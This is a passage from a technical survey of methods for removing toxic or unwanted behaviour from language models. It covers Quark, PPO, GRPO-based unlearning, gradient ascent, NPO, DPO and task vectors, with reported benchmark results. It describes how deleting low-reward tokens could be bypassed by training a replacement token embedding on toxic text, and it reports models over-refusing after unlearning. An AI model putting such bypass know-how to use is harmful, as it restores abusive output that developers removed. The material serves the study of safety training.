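The lowest reward in the top group has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, so "errors" has dropped to r₂ although its reward hasn't changed. "Worth seeing" also gets r₂, even though the model generated it after r₃, because the label depends on the text's score and not on the token that preceded it. The average reward has risen from 0.93 to 0.96 in the top group, from 0.58 to 0.88 in the middle and from 0.18 to 0.23 at the bottom, so each token stands for cleaner text in the next round of training.

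### What Quark took from earlier methods

The idea of penalising distance from the original model came from work with Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO to train GPT-2 on a reward model fitted to human choices between texts. They subtracted a penalty from each output's reward:

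R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

The penalty kept the model's output varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model scored reliably. In tasks where people judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

On average, the subtracted logarithm equals the KL divergence with the new model first, but a single sample can be far from the average. In the earlier three-word example, the divergence in this direction was 0.09, but the logarithm for a sampled word is 0.18, 0.15 or −1.39, so no single draw is close to it. Quark computes the exact divergence at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary, which Lu and colleagues suggest may make training easier. The sum is exact only for the next token, and the passages it covers still depend on the samples in the pool.

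PPO also needs a way to judge whether a reward is good or bad for the situation. It usually uses a value network, an additional model that predicts the expected reward, and subtracts the prediction as a baseline. According to Lu and colleagues, such additional models often double the number of parameters to train. Quark uses its ranking instead of a value network. A reward of 0.90 is good if most of the pool is below it and mediocre if most is above. Ranking also makes the scorer's units irrelevant, since any rescaling that preserves the order gives the same labels. Unlike a value network, though, Quark's ranking can't adjust for a difficult prompt, as the film example showed.

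Quark also doesn't need PPO's limit on the size of each update or its rule for changing β during training. Ziegler and colleagues used such a rule in some experiments because runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the original model. Some recent reinforcement-learning recipes have dropped the penalty itself. Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, as examples.

Quark does not use PPO, although Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe it that way in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*. PPO was one of the methods that Lu and colleagues compared with Quark. The survey also classifies Quark as online, off-policy reinforcement learning. Quark is online because the model keeps generating new training data, and off-policy because the pool still contains text from earlier versions of the model.

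Quark's way of using rewards comes from the Decision Transformer, a GPT-style model that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained on recorded games and simulated robot movements. Before each action, the model's input included the return, the total reward still to come in that recording. At test time, the researchers entered the return they wanted, and the model produced actions to match. In a small example, a model trained only on random walks found shortest paths this way.

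Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model does better by imitating only the best recordings. With plentiful data, imitating the best 10% did about as well as the Decision Transformer, with average scores of 56.7 and 56.1. With scarce data, it did much worse. On the game Breakout, it scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. This bears on Quark's use of toxic samples because poor recordings still contain information about how the game works, just as toxic sentences still contain grammar and facts.

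Lu and colleagues changed the Decision Transformer in two ways. Quark adds new samples as the model improves, instead of learning from a fixed set of recordings. It also uses one reward for the finished output, represented by one token, whereas the Decision Transformer updates the desired return after every step. A single reward suits a toxicity scorer because the scorer rates whole passages.

The tokens are modelled on the control codes that Keskar, McCann and colleagues introduced in *CTRL* (2019). They trained a 1.63-billion-parameter language model on text with a code in front, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews", so that a user could choose the kind of text it generated. Reviews could also carry a star rating. These codes came from the source of the text and never changed, whereas Quark calculates its codes from a score and reassigns them in every round. This may explain part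 of its advantage over the fixed toxic and non-toxic marks that Gehman and colleagues tried.

### In what sense Quark unlearns

The general unlearning objective that Li and colleagues give raises the model's prediction error on the forget set. Quark instead lowers the prediction error on toxic samples when r₁ precedes them, as the "idiot" example shows. Lu and colleagues describe their aim as similar to editing a model, "but for rewards rather than datapoints". Quark is unlearning only in the sense that it changes the behaviour the operator gets by default.

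A model trained with Quark can still produce toxic text, because it learns to do so when given a low reward token. If a program chose the reward token at random each time, a well-trained Quark model would roughly reproduce the mixture of text in the pool, including the insults. Lu and colleagues found that throughout training, outputs were most toxic after the lowest token and became steadily less toxic with each higher one. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the return they asked for from the Decision Transformer was highly correlated with the return they got, over a wide range.

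Quark weakens the toxic mode somewhat. Lu and colleagues report that toxicity fell during training for all the tokens, including the lowest. The growth of the pool is a likely reason, because r₁ stands for the worst fifth of the pool (K = 5), not a fixed level of toxicity. They sampled new outputs 16 times during training. If each round added as many outputs as the initial pool contained, the final worst fifth would be more than three times the size of that pool, and at least two thirds of it would be text the model had written when given the top token. The original insults would still be labelled r₁, but so would a great deal of milder text.

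In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) deliberately kept undesirable text in the training data and labelled it from the start of pretraining. They trained small models on 3.32 billion tokens, with a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence according to its toxicity score. Text generated with the "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for an ordinarily pretrained model. The labelled model did about as well on other language tasks. Korbak and colleagues argue that removing all the bad text would harm a model's abilities, and that labels let it learn from such text without imitating it. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same labels reduced toxicity much less. Labelling therefore seems to work better before a model has learned the behaviour than afterwards, although for an existing model that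 would mean repeating the pretraining.

Access to the toxic mode depends on who controls the reward token. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add r_K to every prompt and block the other reward tokens. Someone who downloads the weights can use r₁ instead, or leave the reward token out. Quark never trains on prompts without a reward token, so its objective doesn't determine what the model produces in that case.

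Lu and colleagues propose deleting the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before a public release. This is simple because each embedding is a separate row in a table, and it prevents anyone from using those tokens directly. They acknowledge that it "doesn't fully mitigate undesirable behavior" and expect only that the rate of such behavior would probably fall. They infer this from the correlation between tokens and rewards rather than from an experiment on a model with the tokens removed.

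The deletion also removes very little of the model. In the version of GPT-2 that Lu and colleagues used for toxicity, each embedding consists of 1,280 numbers. Deleting four of the five reward tokens removes 5,120 numbers and leaves about 774 million weights unchanged, including those that learned to produce abuse in response to r₁. An attacker could add a new token and train only its 1,280 numbers on toxic sentences, with the rest of the model frozen. Lu and colleagues compare reward tokens to prompt encodings, which are vectors that researchers tune in this way to make a fixed model perform a task. It is an open question whether a replacement for r₁ would be easier to find in a Quark model than in the original GPT-2, but nothing in Quark's objective makes it harder.

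## Quark's results and the choice of its settings

In the main 2022 experiment, Quark made GPT-2 far less toxic while keeping its text fluent. PPO did nearly as well. The comparisons with older methods are less reliable. Researchers have since reused parts of the method, but no one appears to have published a test of Quark itself on a current model.

### The toxicity experiment

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective as the scorer. They used five quantiles, set β to 0.05 and ran 8,000 training steps of 128 examples each, pausing 16 times to sample new outputs. This took about 100 hours of GPU time. They then sampled 25 continuations from the model for each of 10,000 non-toxic test prompts.

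| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

The reduction in toxicity carried over to WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story prompts not used in training. The toxicity probability there fell from 0.610 to 0.018 with Quark and to 0.048 with PPO.

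Because Perspective also supplied the reward, some of the improvement may come from text whose toxicity it scores too low. The scores were also collected at different times. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022 for Quark and PPO, but copied every other row, including plain GPT-2's, from the 2021 DExperts paper. Changes to Perspective are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.520 to 0.035, but they could explain part of the gap between Quark and DExperts.

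The perplexities listed for the older methods are also doubtful. The Quark paper lists PPLM's perplexity as 32.58, nearly three times GPT-2's 11.31, even though PPLM barely changed GPT-2's toxicity. The DExperts paper had given GPT-2 a perplexity of 25.45, so the two papers probably calculated it differently. Measured against 25.45, DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, close to PPO's 26% increase and well above Quark's 10%.

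The comparison with PPO is the most reliable, because Lu and colleagues ran both methods themselves. The gap is small. If each method's continuations were all equally likely to be toxic, 0.18% of PPO's and 0.14% of Quark's would be toxic. With 10,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts alone would rarely produce this gap, but training runs of the same method can also differ, and the paper gives no error bars. It describes a grid search over Quark's settings but not over PPO's.

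In a follow-up study, *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to steer GPT-2 and compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms for training it. This time PPO had a lower toxicity probability than Quark (0.029 against 0.031), reversing the earlier order, while Quark had slightly better perplexity (11.94 against 12.47). On this evidence the two methods are about equally effective, and Quark's main advantage is its simplicity.

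### What human raters saw

Lu and colleagues also paid people to compare pairs of continuations and choose the less toxic one. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, raters chose Quark over plain GPT-2 in 21% of comparisons and GPT-2 over Quark in 7%. They chose Quark and PPO equally often, in 12% of comparisons each. The result against DAPT was the same, although the paper's text describes Quark as less toxic than every baseline. On WritingPrompts, raters favoured Quark over PPO by 15% to 8%.

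The tie with DAPT is surprising, since Perspective scored DAPT's toxicity probability at 0.360, ten times Quark's. It probably arose because raters seldom saw anything toxic. They compared randomly drawn continuations, about 200 times for each pair of models. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.360 would mean that 1.8% of DAPT's continuations were toxic, or three or four in 200. A test of this size can confirm an improvement over plain GPT-2 but can hardly distinguish between the better methods. Raters did find Quark's text more fluent than PPO's, by 28% to 18%.

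### What each setting does

To find out which parts of Quark matter, Lu and colleagues changed them one at a time and measured the results on a separate set of validation prompts:

| Version | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Quark | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 13.29 |
| KL estimated from single sampled tokens | 0.194 | 13.86 |
| New outputs sampled with a random reward token | 0.286 | 12.40 |
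| New outputs sampled from the original model | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Top quantile only, no reward token | 0.263 | 14.19 |
| Top quantile only, with its reward token | 0.115 | 21.92 |

Raising the KL weight β makes the text more fluent and slightly more toxic. The original model would make up 23% of the theoretical optimum at β = 0.3, the highest value in the grid search, and 4.8% at 0.05. When β is too high, toxicity stops falling and perplexity stays close to the original model's, and when it is too low, perplexity climbs.

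The divergence penalty is part of Quark's objective, but removing it raised perplexity by only 0.57 and hardly changed toxicity. Estimating the divergence from single tokens gave worse perplexity than using no penalty, which Lu and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimate.

Quark divides its pool of samples by reward into K quantiles. With K = 2, the top reward token marks the better half of the pool, and with K = 10 it marks the best tenth. Raising K lowers toxicity, but it also moves the model further from the original and makes its text slightly worse. Toxic outputs are presumably a minority of the pool, so even two quantiles would keep them out of the top group. The benefit of a larger K must therefore come mostly from favoring the mildest text over text that is only acceptable. If K is too small, toxicity levels off early, and if it is too large, perplexity rises.

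With the number of training steps fixed, sampling more often lowered toxicity and made the text more varied. Perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that a larger pool reduces overfitting at first, but that the usual trade-off between toxicity and fluency later dominates. They chose 16 rounds, the most they tried, so the best number may be higher. Scoring one output for each of 85,000 prompts takes about 1.4 million scores over 16 rounds, and the researchers had to request a higher Perspective quota.

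When Quark sampled with a random reward token instead of the highest one, average maximum toxicity was 0.286, almost the same as when the original model generated all new outputs (0.291). In both cases perplexity was slightly better than standard Quark's, so a run with good fluency but disappointing toxicity may have a fault in its sampling step. Toxicity probability was 0.183 when the original model generated the outputs and 0.035 with standard Quark, so most of the further improvement depends on the model learning from its own better outputs.

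Training on the top quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity of any version but the worst text. The clearest sign was heavy repetition. The number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the length of the text fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, and the arithmetic supports this. If the first pool held one output per prompt, its top quantile would contain about 17,000 outputs. Training draws 64,000 examples before the next sampling round. Drawing them evenly from five quantiles would use each top output less than once on average, while drawing them all from the top quantile would use each nearly four times.

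Training on the top quantile without a reward token gave a toxicity of 0.263, against 0.115 with the token. A token that precedes every example carries no information, so the two versions should have behaved similarly. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so this comparison is weak evidence that the tokens themselves help.

Choosing settings by toxicity alone would favor the top-quantile version, which is repetitive. A sound choice also considers perplexity and the share of distinct word sequences. The 2022 values are only a starting point for other tasks. To reduce repetition, Lu and colleagues used eight quantiles, a β of 0.01 and 60,000 steps, which took about 600 GPU hours.

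### Sentiment and repetition

For sentiment, the reward came from a classifier that rates text as positive or negative. After negative prompts, none of GPT-2's continuations were positive, compared with 46.6% of Quark's, 43.1% of PPO's and 36.4% of DExperts'. Lu and colleagues then reversed the reward to favor negative text, and the share of positive continuations after positive prompts fell from 99.1% to 27.5%. They acknowledge that someone could also use the method to make a model worse.

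The repetition experiment used the smallest GPT-2 model, which tends to repeat itself when it always picks the most probable token. The reward was the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were distinct. The main competitor was unlikelihood training, which adds a term to the ordinary objective that directly lowers the probability of chosen tokens, here repeated ones. On the same diversity measure, the ordinarily trained model scored 0.04, Quark 0.35, unlikelihood training 0.61 and the two methods combined 0.67. Human raters gave them overall quality scores of 1.96, 2.77, 3.00 and 3.87 out of 5, respectively, and gave the real Wikipedia text 4.07.

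Lu and colleagues were not surprised that unlikelihood training outperformed Quark when each was used alone. A program can identify a repeated token as soon as it appears, so training can penalise that token directly. Quark uses a single score for the whole passage, which is less effective for reducing repetition, though for toxicity there is often no better signal available.

### Quark on later models

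The newest model with which anyone seems to have used Quark is text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Lu, Brahman and colleagues had no access to its weights, so they trained a GPT-2-sized adapter with Quark and multiplied its probability for each token by GPT-3's:

p(y) ∝ p_GPT-3(y) · p_adapter(y)

GPT-3's toxicity probability fell from 0.197 to 0.028, and its perplexity rose from 10.65 to 12.68. An adapter trained only with GPT-2 still lowered GPT-3's toxicity probability to 0.056, so what it learned was not specific to one model. Like DExperts, the adapter steers the model during generation rather than making it unlearn harmful outputs.

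No independent reimplementation of the 2022 toxicity experiment seems to exist. Later papers tend to copy the original figures. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) lists them beside results for newer methods and warns that the versions of Perspective may differ. It also gives a reason not to assume that results on GPT-2 carry over to other models. Its steering method, SASA, reached a toxicity probability of 0.008 on GPT-2 large but 0.021 on Llama 2 7B, even though Llama 2 scored only 0.190 without steering. RAD, a competing method, reached 0.012 on GPT-2 large and 0.027 on Llama 2 7B.

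Some work on this benchmark still uses small models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) used Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, and used the same open classifier, toxic-bert, for both training reward and evaluation. But it improves on the usual worst-case measure, the maximum, by drawing 64 responses per prompt and averaging a chosen share of the worst ones, which makes the result less sensitive to a single outlier.

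### Reward tokens and ranks in newer methods

Most of Quark's recent relatives use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If six of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the advantages are 0.58 for each of the six and −1.73 for each of the two. Like Quark, GRPO needs no value network, but it compares answers to the same prompt instead of ranking outputs across all prompts.

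If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This would often happen with a yes-or-no toxicity reward, because at a toxic rate of 2.9%, about 79% of groups of eight would contain no toxic answer. A graded score reduces the problem because clean answers still receive slightly different scores.

Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use reward tokens to keep the answers in each GRPO group varied. They first train a model on successful and failed attempts at a task, each labelled with a high- or low-reward token, much as Quark would with K = 2. Then, during GRPO, they put different tokens in front of different answers in a group. The task was calling software tools over several turns, not detoxification. Accuracy rose from 73.75% with ordinary GRPO to 85.00% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 46.25% to 48.75% on Llama 3.1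 8B. The percentages imply a test of 80 tasks, so the gain on Llama was two tasks. Without the labelled training beforehand, the tokens brought no gain on either model.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) also ranks outputs, but without Quark's reward tokens. It replaces an output's reward with the share of the original model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. This ranks outputs separately for each prompt, so a difficult prompt doesn't push all its outputs into the low groups, as it can in Quark.

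The ranks also solve a mathematical problem. Under a KL penalty of the kind usual in reinforcement learning, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(R/β)/Z, where R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is a sum over every possible output, so normally nobody can calculate it. Ranks, however, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives

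Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, the best output becomes about 10 times as likely as before, while a middling one becomes about 0.07 times as likely. The model can learn these targets by ordinary regression, with no sampling during training. *Apertus* (2025) used this method to align versions of an open language model with 8 and 70 billion weights. Compared with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the method did about as well on the smaller version and better on the larger.

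### Unlearning with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports the closest experiment to Quark's on a more recent model, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B with rewards from a guard model. GRPO cut the average harmfulness score from 0.19 to 0.03 and left helpfulness about the same. PPO cut the harmfulness score only to 0.16, which was not a statistically significant change. The paper lists a single PPO configuration, so the result may reflect those settings more than PPO itself.

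Most other recent work removes knowledge instead of toxicity. PURGE, from *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026), makes a model stop talking about a particular person. GPT-4 extracts telling names and terms from the model's answers about that person, and the researchers keep 50 of them. GRPO then trains the model with a reward of 1 for an answer that contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise.

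On Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, PURGE lowered the score on questions about the people to be forgotten from 0.523 to 0.422, while NPO, which trains directly on unwanted examples, lowered it to 0.257. PURGE used far less text, about 13,000 tokens per person against 298,000, and its output was the most fluent of the methods tested. Zaradoukas and colleagues list Quark among their predecessors. They acknowledge that a word list misses paraphrases and that the knowledge may still be in the model.

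A reward that only punishes forbidden content also encourages the model to refuse too much. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counters this with matched questions. For example, the model earns a reward for refusing a question about Stephen King and for answering the same question about J. K. Rowling. Ordinary training on refusals comes first, because reinforcement learning cannot reward refusals that the model never produces. *ASRU* (2026) extends the approach to models that also process images. Quark's toxicity experiment has no equivalent of the matched questions, though they would suit it, because harmless examples are needed to offset a scorer that overrates the toxicity of any mention of gay people.

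In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with PURGE's word lists and with three other rewards. They used a separate judge to examine the models' answers to questions held back from training. With the word-list reward, the smallest model refused or avoided 98% of the questions in the median case. The largest did so for only 18%, but half its answers revealed the forbidden information in other words.

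The standard benchmark did not show these differences. On the 3-billion-weight model, the word-list reward improved the forgetting score by 0.32, and a reward for simply refusing improved it by 0.26. The best results came from a reward based on a language model's judgment of whether the answer was useful and free of the forbidden information. With this reward, leaks fell to 1–3% in the median case, and nearly all answers offered something useful on the broader subject. The study covers ten people with one training run each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

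A low toxicity score does not show what text replaced the insults. Lu and colleagues checked the replacement text only through human raters, who found Quark's continuations more relevant to the prompt than plain GPT-2's in 22% of comparisons and less relevant in 14%.

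## Penalising harmful examples directly

Quark has to sample and score new outputs throughout training. Training the model to assign lower probability to a fixed collection of harmful text takes less compute and needs no scorer. However, the harmful examples don't show the model what to write instead.

### Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p(y | x), where y is a text and x the prompt before it. Unlikelihood training, which did better than Quark against repetition, comes from *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019). At each position its loss is

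−log p(xₜ) − α · Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

where xₜ is the real next token, c runs over the unwanted tokens and α sets the strength of the penalty. For Welleck and colleagues, the unwanted tokens were ones that had already appeared in the text. They also cite a related technique, negative training, which other researchers had used to prevent malicious replies from dialogue models.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising log p(y | x) for each harmful answer y.

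As an unwanted token becomes rarer, unlikelihood training pushes its logit down less, while gradient ascent pushes it down more. If the token has probability p, the push is p under unlikelihood training (with α = 1) and 1 − p under gradient ascent. The pushes are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01 they are 0.01 and 0.99. The unlikelihood penalty also has a minimum of zero, whereas log p, which gradient ascent minimises, has no lower bound.

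Unlikelihood training also raises the probability of the real next token, so the probability it removes from unwanted tokens shifts towards a sensible alternative. A forget set of harmful answers contains no such alternative. Gradient ascent also penalises every token in an answer, so it lowers the probability of ordinary words such as "the" and "is" as well as that of the insult.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the usual result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. Each ascent step can change the output by a constant amount even for an example the model has already unlearned, so the model keeps moving away from the original model and ends up writing gibberish.

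Researchers therefore add terms to keep the model from changing too much. A retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and a KL term limits drift from the reference model on ordinary prompts. These help, but they don't always prevent collapse. Zhang and colleagues tested ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about 200 fictitious authors and then must forget some of them. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, ascent worked best after six training steps and then deteriorated sharply, with or without a retain loss. Stopping early would avoid the damage, but the best stopping point varied from case to case with no discernible pattern. Ascent can also make gradients explode. In experiments with Llama 3 8B and harmful answers, *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) had to tune a cap on gradient size for two ascent-based variants.

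### An early test on harmful answers

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to apply ascent to harmful behaviour in language models. Their forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. For ordinary data they used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The training loss had three parts:

−ε₁ · L(harmful answers) + ε₂ · L(random answers) + ε₃ · KL(p₀ ‖ p) on ordinary answers

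L is the ordinary loss, computed only on the answer, and the ε's are weights. The middle term trains the model to respond to harmful questions with unrelated answers taken from the ordinary data. These answers are useless but grammatical, so training on them helps the model keep its ability to write sentences.

In their gradient ascent experiments, the KL term preserved ordinary behaviour better than further training on ordinary answers did. The ordinary data also needed the same format as the harmful data, because otherwise the model could learn to respond to a prompt's format and ignore its content.

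The loss on the forget set was a poor guide to progress. In a trial of gradient ascent alone on the open model OPT-1.3B, the loss had passed 60 after about 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful questions with only blank space and ordinary ones with nonsense. The harmful answers probably persisted because the loss covers only the stored answers, and a model can make those extremely improbable while still being able to produce many others. Yao and colleagues recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply.

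With the KL term in place, they measured these rates of harmful output on questions that were not in the forget set:

| Model | Original | Ascent and KL | Ascent, KL and random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |

Each run used 1,000 batches of one or two examples, so at most about 2,000 harmful answers were enough. Each rate is based on answers to 200 questions, judged by a classifier also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

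The harmful rate can be low even when the model's answers are poor. After ascent with KL, most of OPT-1.3B's responses to harmful questions were blank space or strings of repeated characters, so the share of distinct tokens fell from 80% to about 10%. Yao and colleagues accept this, arguing that a developer with few resources should first stop the harm. They also suggest a simple improvement, replacing the random answers with a fixed refusal. On OPT-1.3B, this kept the harmful rate at 3% and brought the share of distinct tokens back to 82%.

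Ascent took about 2% as long as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the same GPU. RLHF here meant supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then PPO. After RLHF, OPT-1.3B gave 15 harmful answers in 200 (7.5%), compared with 14 after ascent with random answers and 6 after ascent without them. The comparison is biased towards ascent, because blank space counts as harmless and the RLHF run used mostly default settings. It still shows that ascent can stop harmful answers with very little computation.

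Yao and colleagues leave Quark out of their discussion because it needs good examples as well as bad ones. Quark can generate both kinds itself, but only with a scorer to tell them apart.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation, or NPO, to give ascent the brake it lacks. Let r be the ratio of the new model's probability for a harmful answer to the original model's:

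r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

At the start of training r is 1, and it falls as the model unlearns the answer. The NPO loss for one example is

(2/b) · log(1 + rᵇ)

where b is a positive number that the developer chooses. (Zhang and colleagues call it β, but it isn't the KL weight that β stands for in Quark.) The loss can't fall below zero.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. Since p₀ is fixed, a small change in log p changes log r by the same amount, and the derivative of rᵇ with respect to log r is b · rᵇ. The derivative of the loss with respect to log p is therefore

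(2/b) · b · rᵇ / (1 + rᵇ) = 2rᵇ / (1 + rᵇ)

Gradient ascent minimises log p itself, so the derivative of its loss with respect to log p is 1. The NPO gradient is therefore the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2rᵇ/(1 + rᵇ). At r = 1 the weight is 1, so NPO starts out the same as ascent. The weight then shrinks separately for each example as the model unlearns it.

How quickly it shrinks depends on b. Suppose the model now gives an answer a thousandth of its original probability, so r = 0.001:

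- With b = 0.1, rᵇ is 0.50 and the weight is 0.67. Training continues at two thirds of ascent's strength.
- With b = 1, rᵇ is 0.001 and the weight is 0.002. Training on this example has practically stopped.

As b approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every r, and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Because r refers to a whole answer, it can become very small after only a mild change to each token. In a 50-token answer, r reaches 0.001 when each token still has 87% of its original probability on average, because 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001. With b = 1, NPO would almost stop at that point. With b = 0.1, the weight doesn't fall to 0.002 until r reaches 10⁻³⁰, when each token has about a quarter of its original probability. Longer answers therefore call for a smaller b.

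NPO slows the model's drift from its original weights but doesn't stop it. For logistic regression, a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. They still recommend adding a retain loss. On TOFU's task of forgetting 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that came close to a model retrained without those authors while staying useful on other questions. A moderate retain loss also improved the forgetting. They suspect that it preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

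TOFU tests knowledge of invented people, so success there may not carry over to toxicity. The dangerous-knowledge objective that Atil and colleagues tried lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. NPO has had mixed results on harmful behaviour. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tried a version of it without safe examples as a baseline on the newer models Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but dropped it because it didn't work well even after much tuning. Liu, Liu and colleagues had more success against stereotypes when they combined NPO with retention and KL terms (*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, 2025).

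### What a paired good answer adds

NPO is a cut-down version of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The DPO loss is

−log σ( b · log[ p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x) ] − b · log[ p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x) ] )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Writing r₊ and r₋ for the two probability ratios turns this into

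log( 1 + (r₋ / r₊)ᵇ )

If r₊ is held at 1, only the rejected answer matters, and the result is the NPO loss apart from the constant factor 2/b.

Training on the good answer shifts probability towards it. For a rude reply to a customer's complaint, the good answer might be a polite reply to the same complaint, so the two differ mostly in rudeness. The upward and downward pushes on words that occur in both answers tend to cancel out, whereas gradient ascent and NPO push all of these words down.

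Preference pairs take more work to collect than bad examples alone, but a model can help write them. Zhang, Jiang and Zou had the model rewrite its own toxic sentences, then used each rewrite as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one.

A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the ratio r₋/r₊, so the loss can fall even when the good answer becomes less likely, as long as the bad answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor. For example, the loss falls if training halves the probability of the good answer and cuts the probability of the bad one to a thousandth of its earlier value. The lost probability goes to other text, which the loss doesn't measure.

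This may have happened to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model described in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026). Its developers tried three times to use DPO to stop it from complying with harmful requests, and failed each time. In one run, the model learned to favour the safe answer in almost every training pair, yet the text it generated didn't change. The developers blame the model's strong existing tendency to comply and a small dataset, although the last attempt used about 28,400 pairs. They advise judging DPO by freely generated text and never by its training scores.

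Results elsewhere range from modest to good:

- *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a text classifier to choose the preferred outputs. DPO cut the toxicity rate from 0.23 to 0.11, while perplexity on text like the training data rose from 39 to 41.
- *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applied DPO to four models and measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts. Neither DPO nor filtering the training data lowered average maximum toxicity by more than a factor of 1.6, or toxicity probability by more than 1.8.
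- *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with two base models and tested them on 500 harmful instructions. Llama 3 8B gave safe responses to 78.3% of them and Mistral 7B to only 45.2%. A variant that improves the openings of answers raised Mistral's figure to 82.1%, probably because a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first few words.

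If the preferred answers are all refusals, the model may learn to refuse in general. On TOFU, DPO-trained models often answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions. DPO's effect can also fade. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that DPO at first made models safer than supervised fine-tuning did, but later training on other data noticeably weakened the safety gain. Earlier work cited by Atil and colleagues found that DPO leaves the model's toxicity-promoting components largely in place and steers its activity around them, which may explain the fading.

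### Subtracting a toxic task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, make a model worse in order to make it better. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text in the ordinary way.
2. Subtract the original weights θ₀ from the copy's weights. The difference, τ = θ_toxic − θ₀, is called a task vector.
3. Subtract a multiple of that difference from the original model: θ_new = θ₀ − λτ.

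If toxic training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the new model's weight is 0.47 with λ = 1 and 0.485 with λ = 0.5. The method assumes that a step in the opposite direction has roughly the opposite effect. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, so Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing different values on held-out data, which requires no retraining.

Subtracting a task vector resembles gradient ascent in that both use toxic text to find a direction and move the model's weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent recalculates its direction after every step, even once the model has begun to break down. A task vector comes from ordinary training, which has a natural end, and the developer subtracts it in a single step of known length.

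For the toxic text, Ilharco and colleagues used comments from Civil Comments, an annotated collection of online comments, with toxicity scores above 0.8. They tested GPT-2 large by scoring 1,000 outputs with Detoxify and measuring perplexity on WikiText:

| Version of GPT-2 large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
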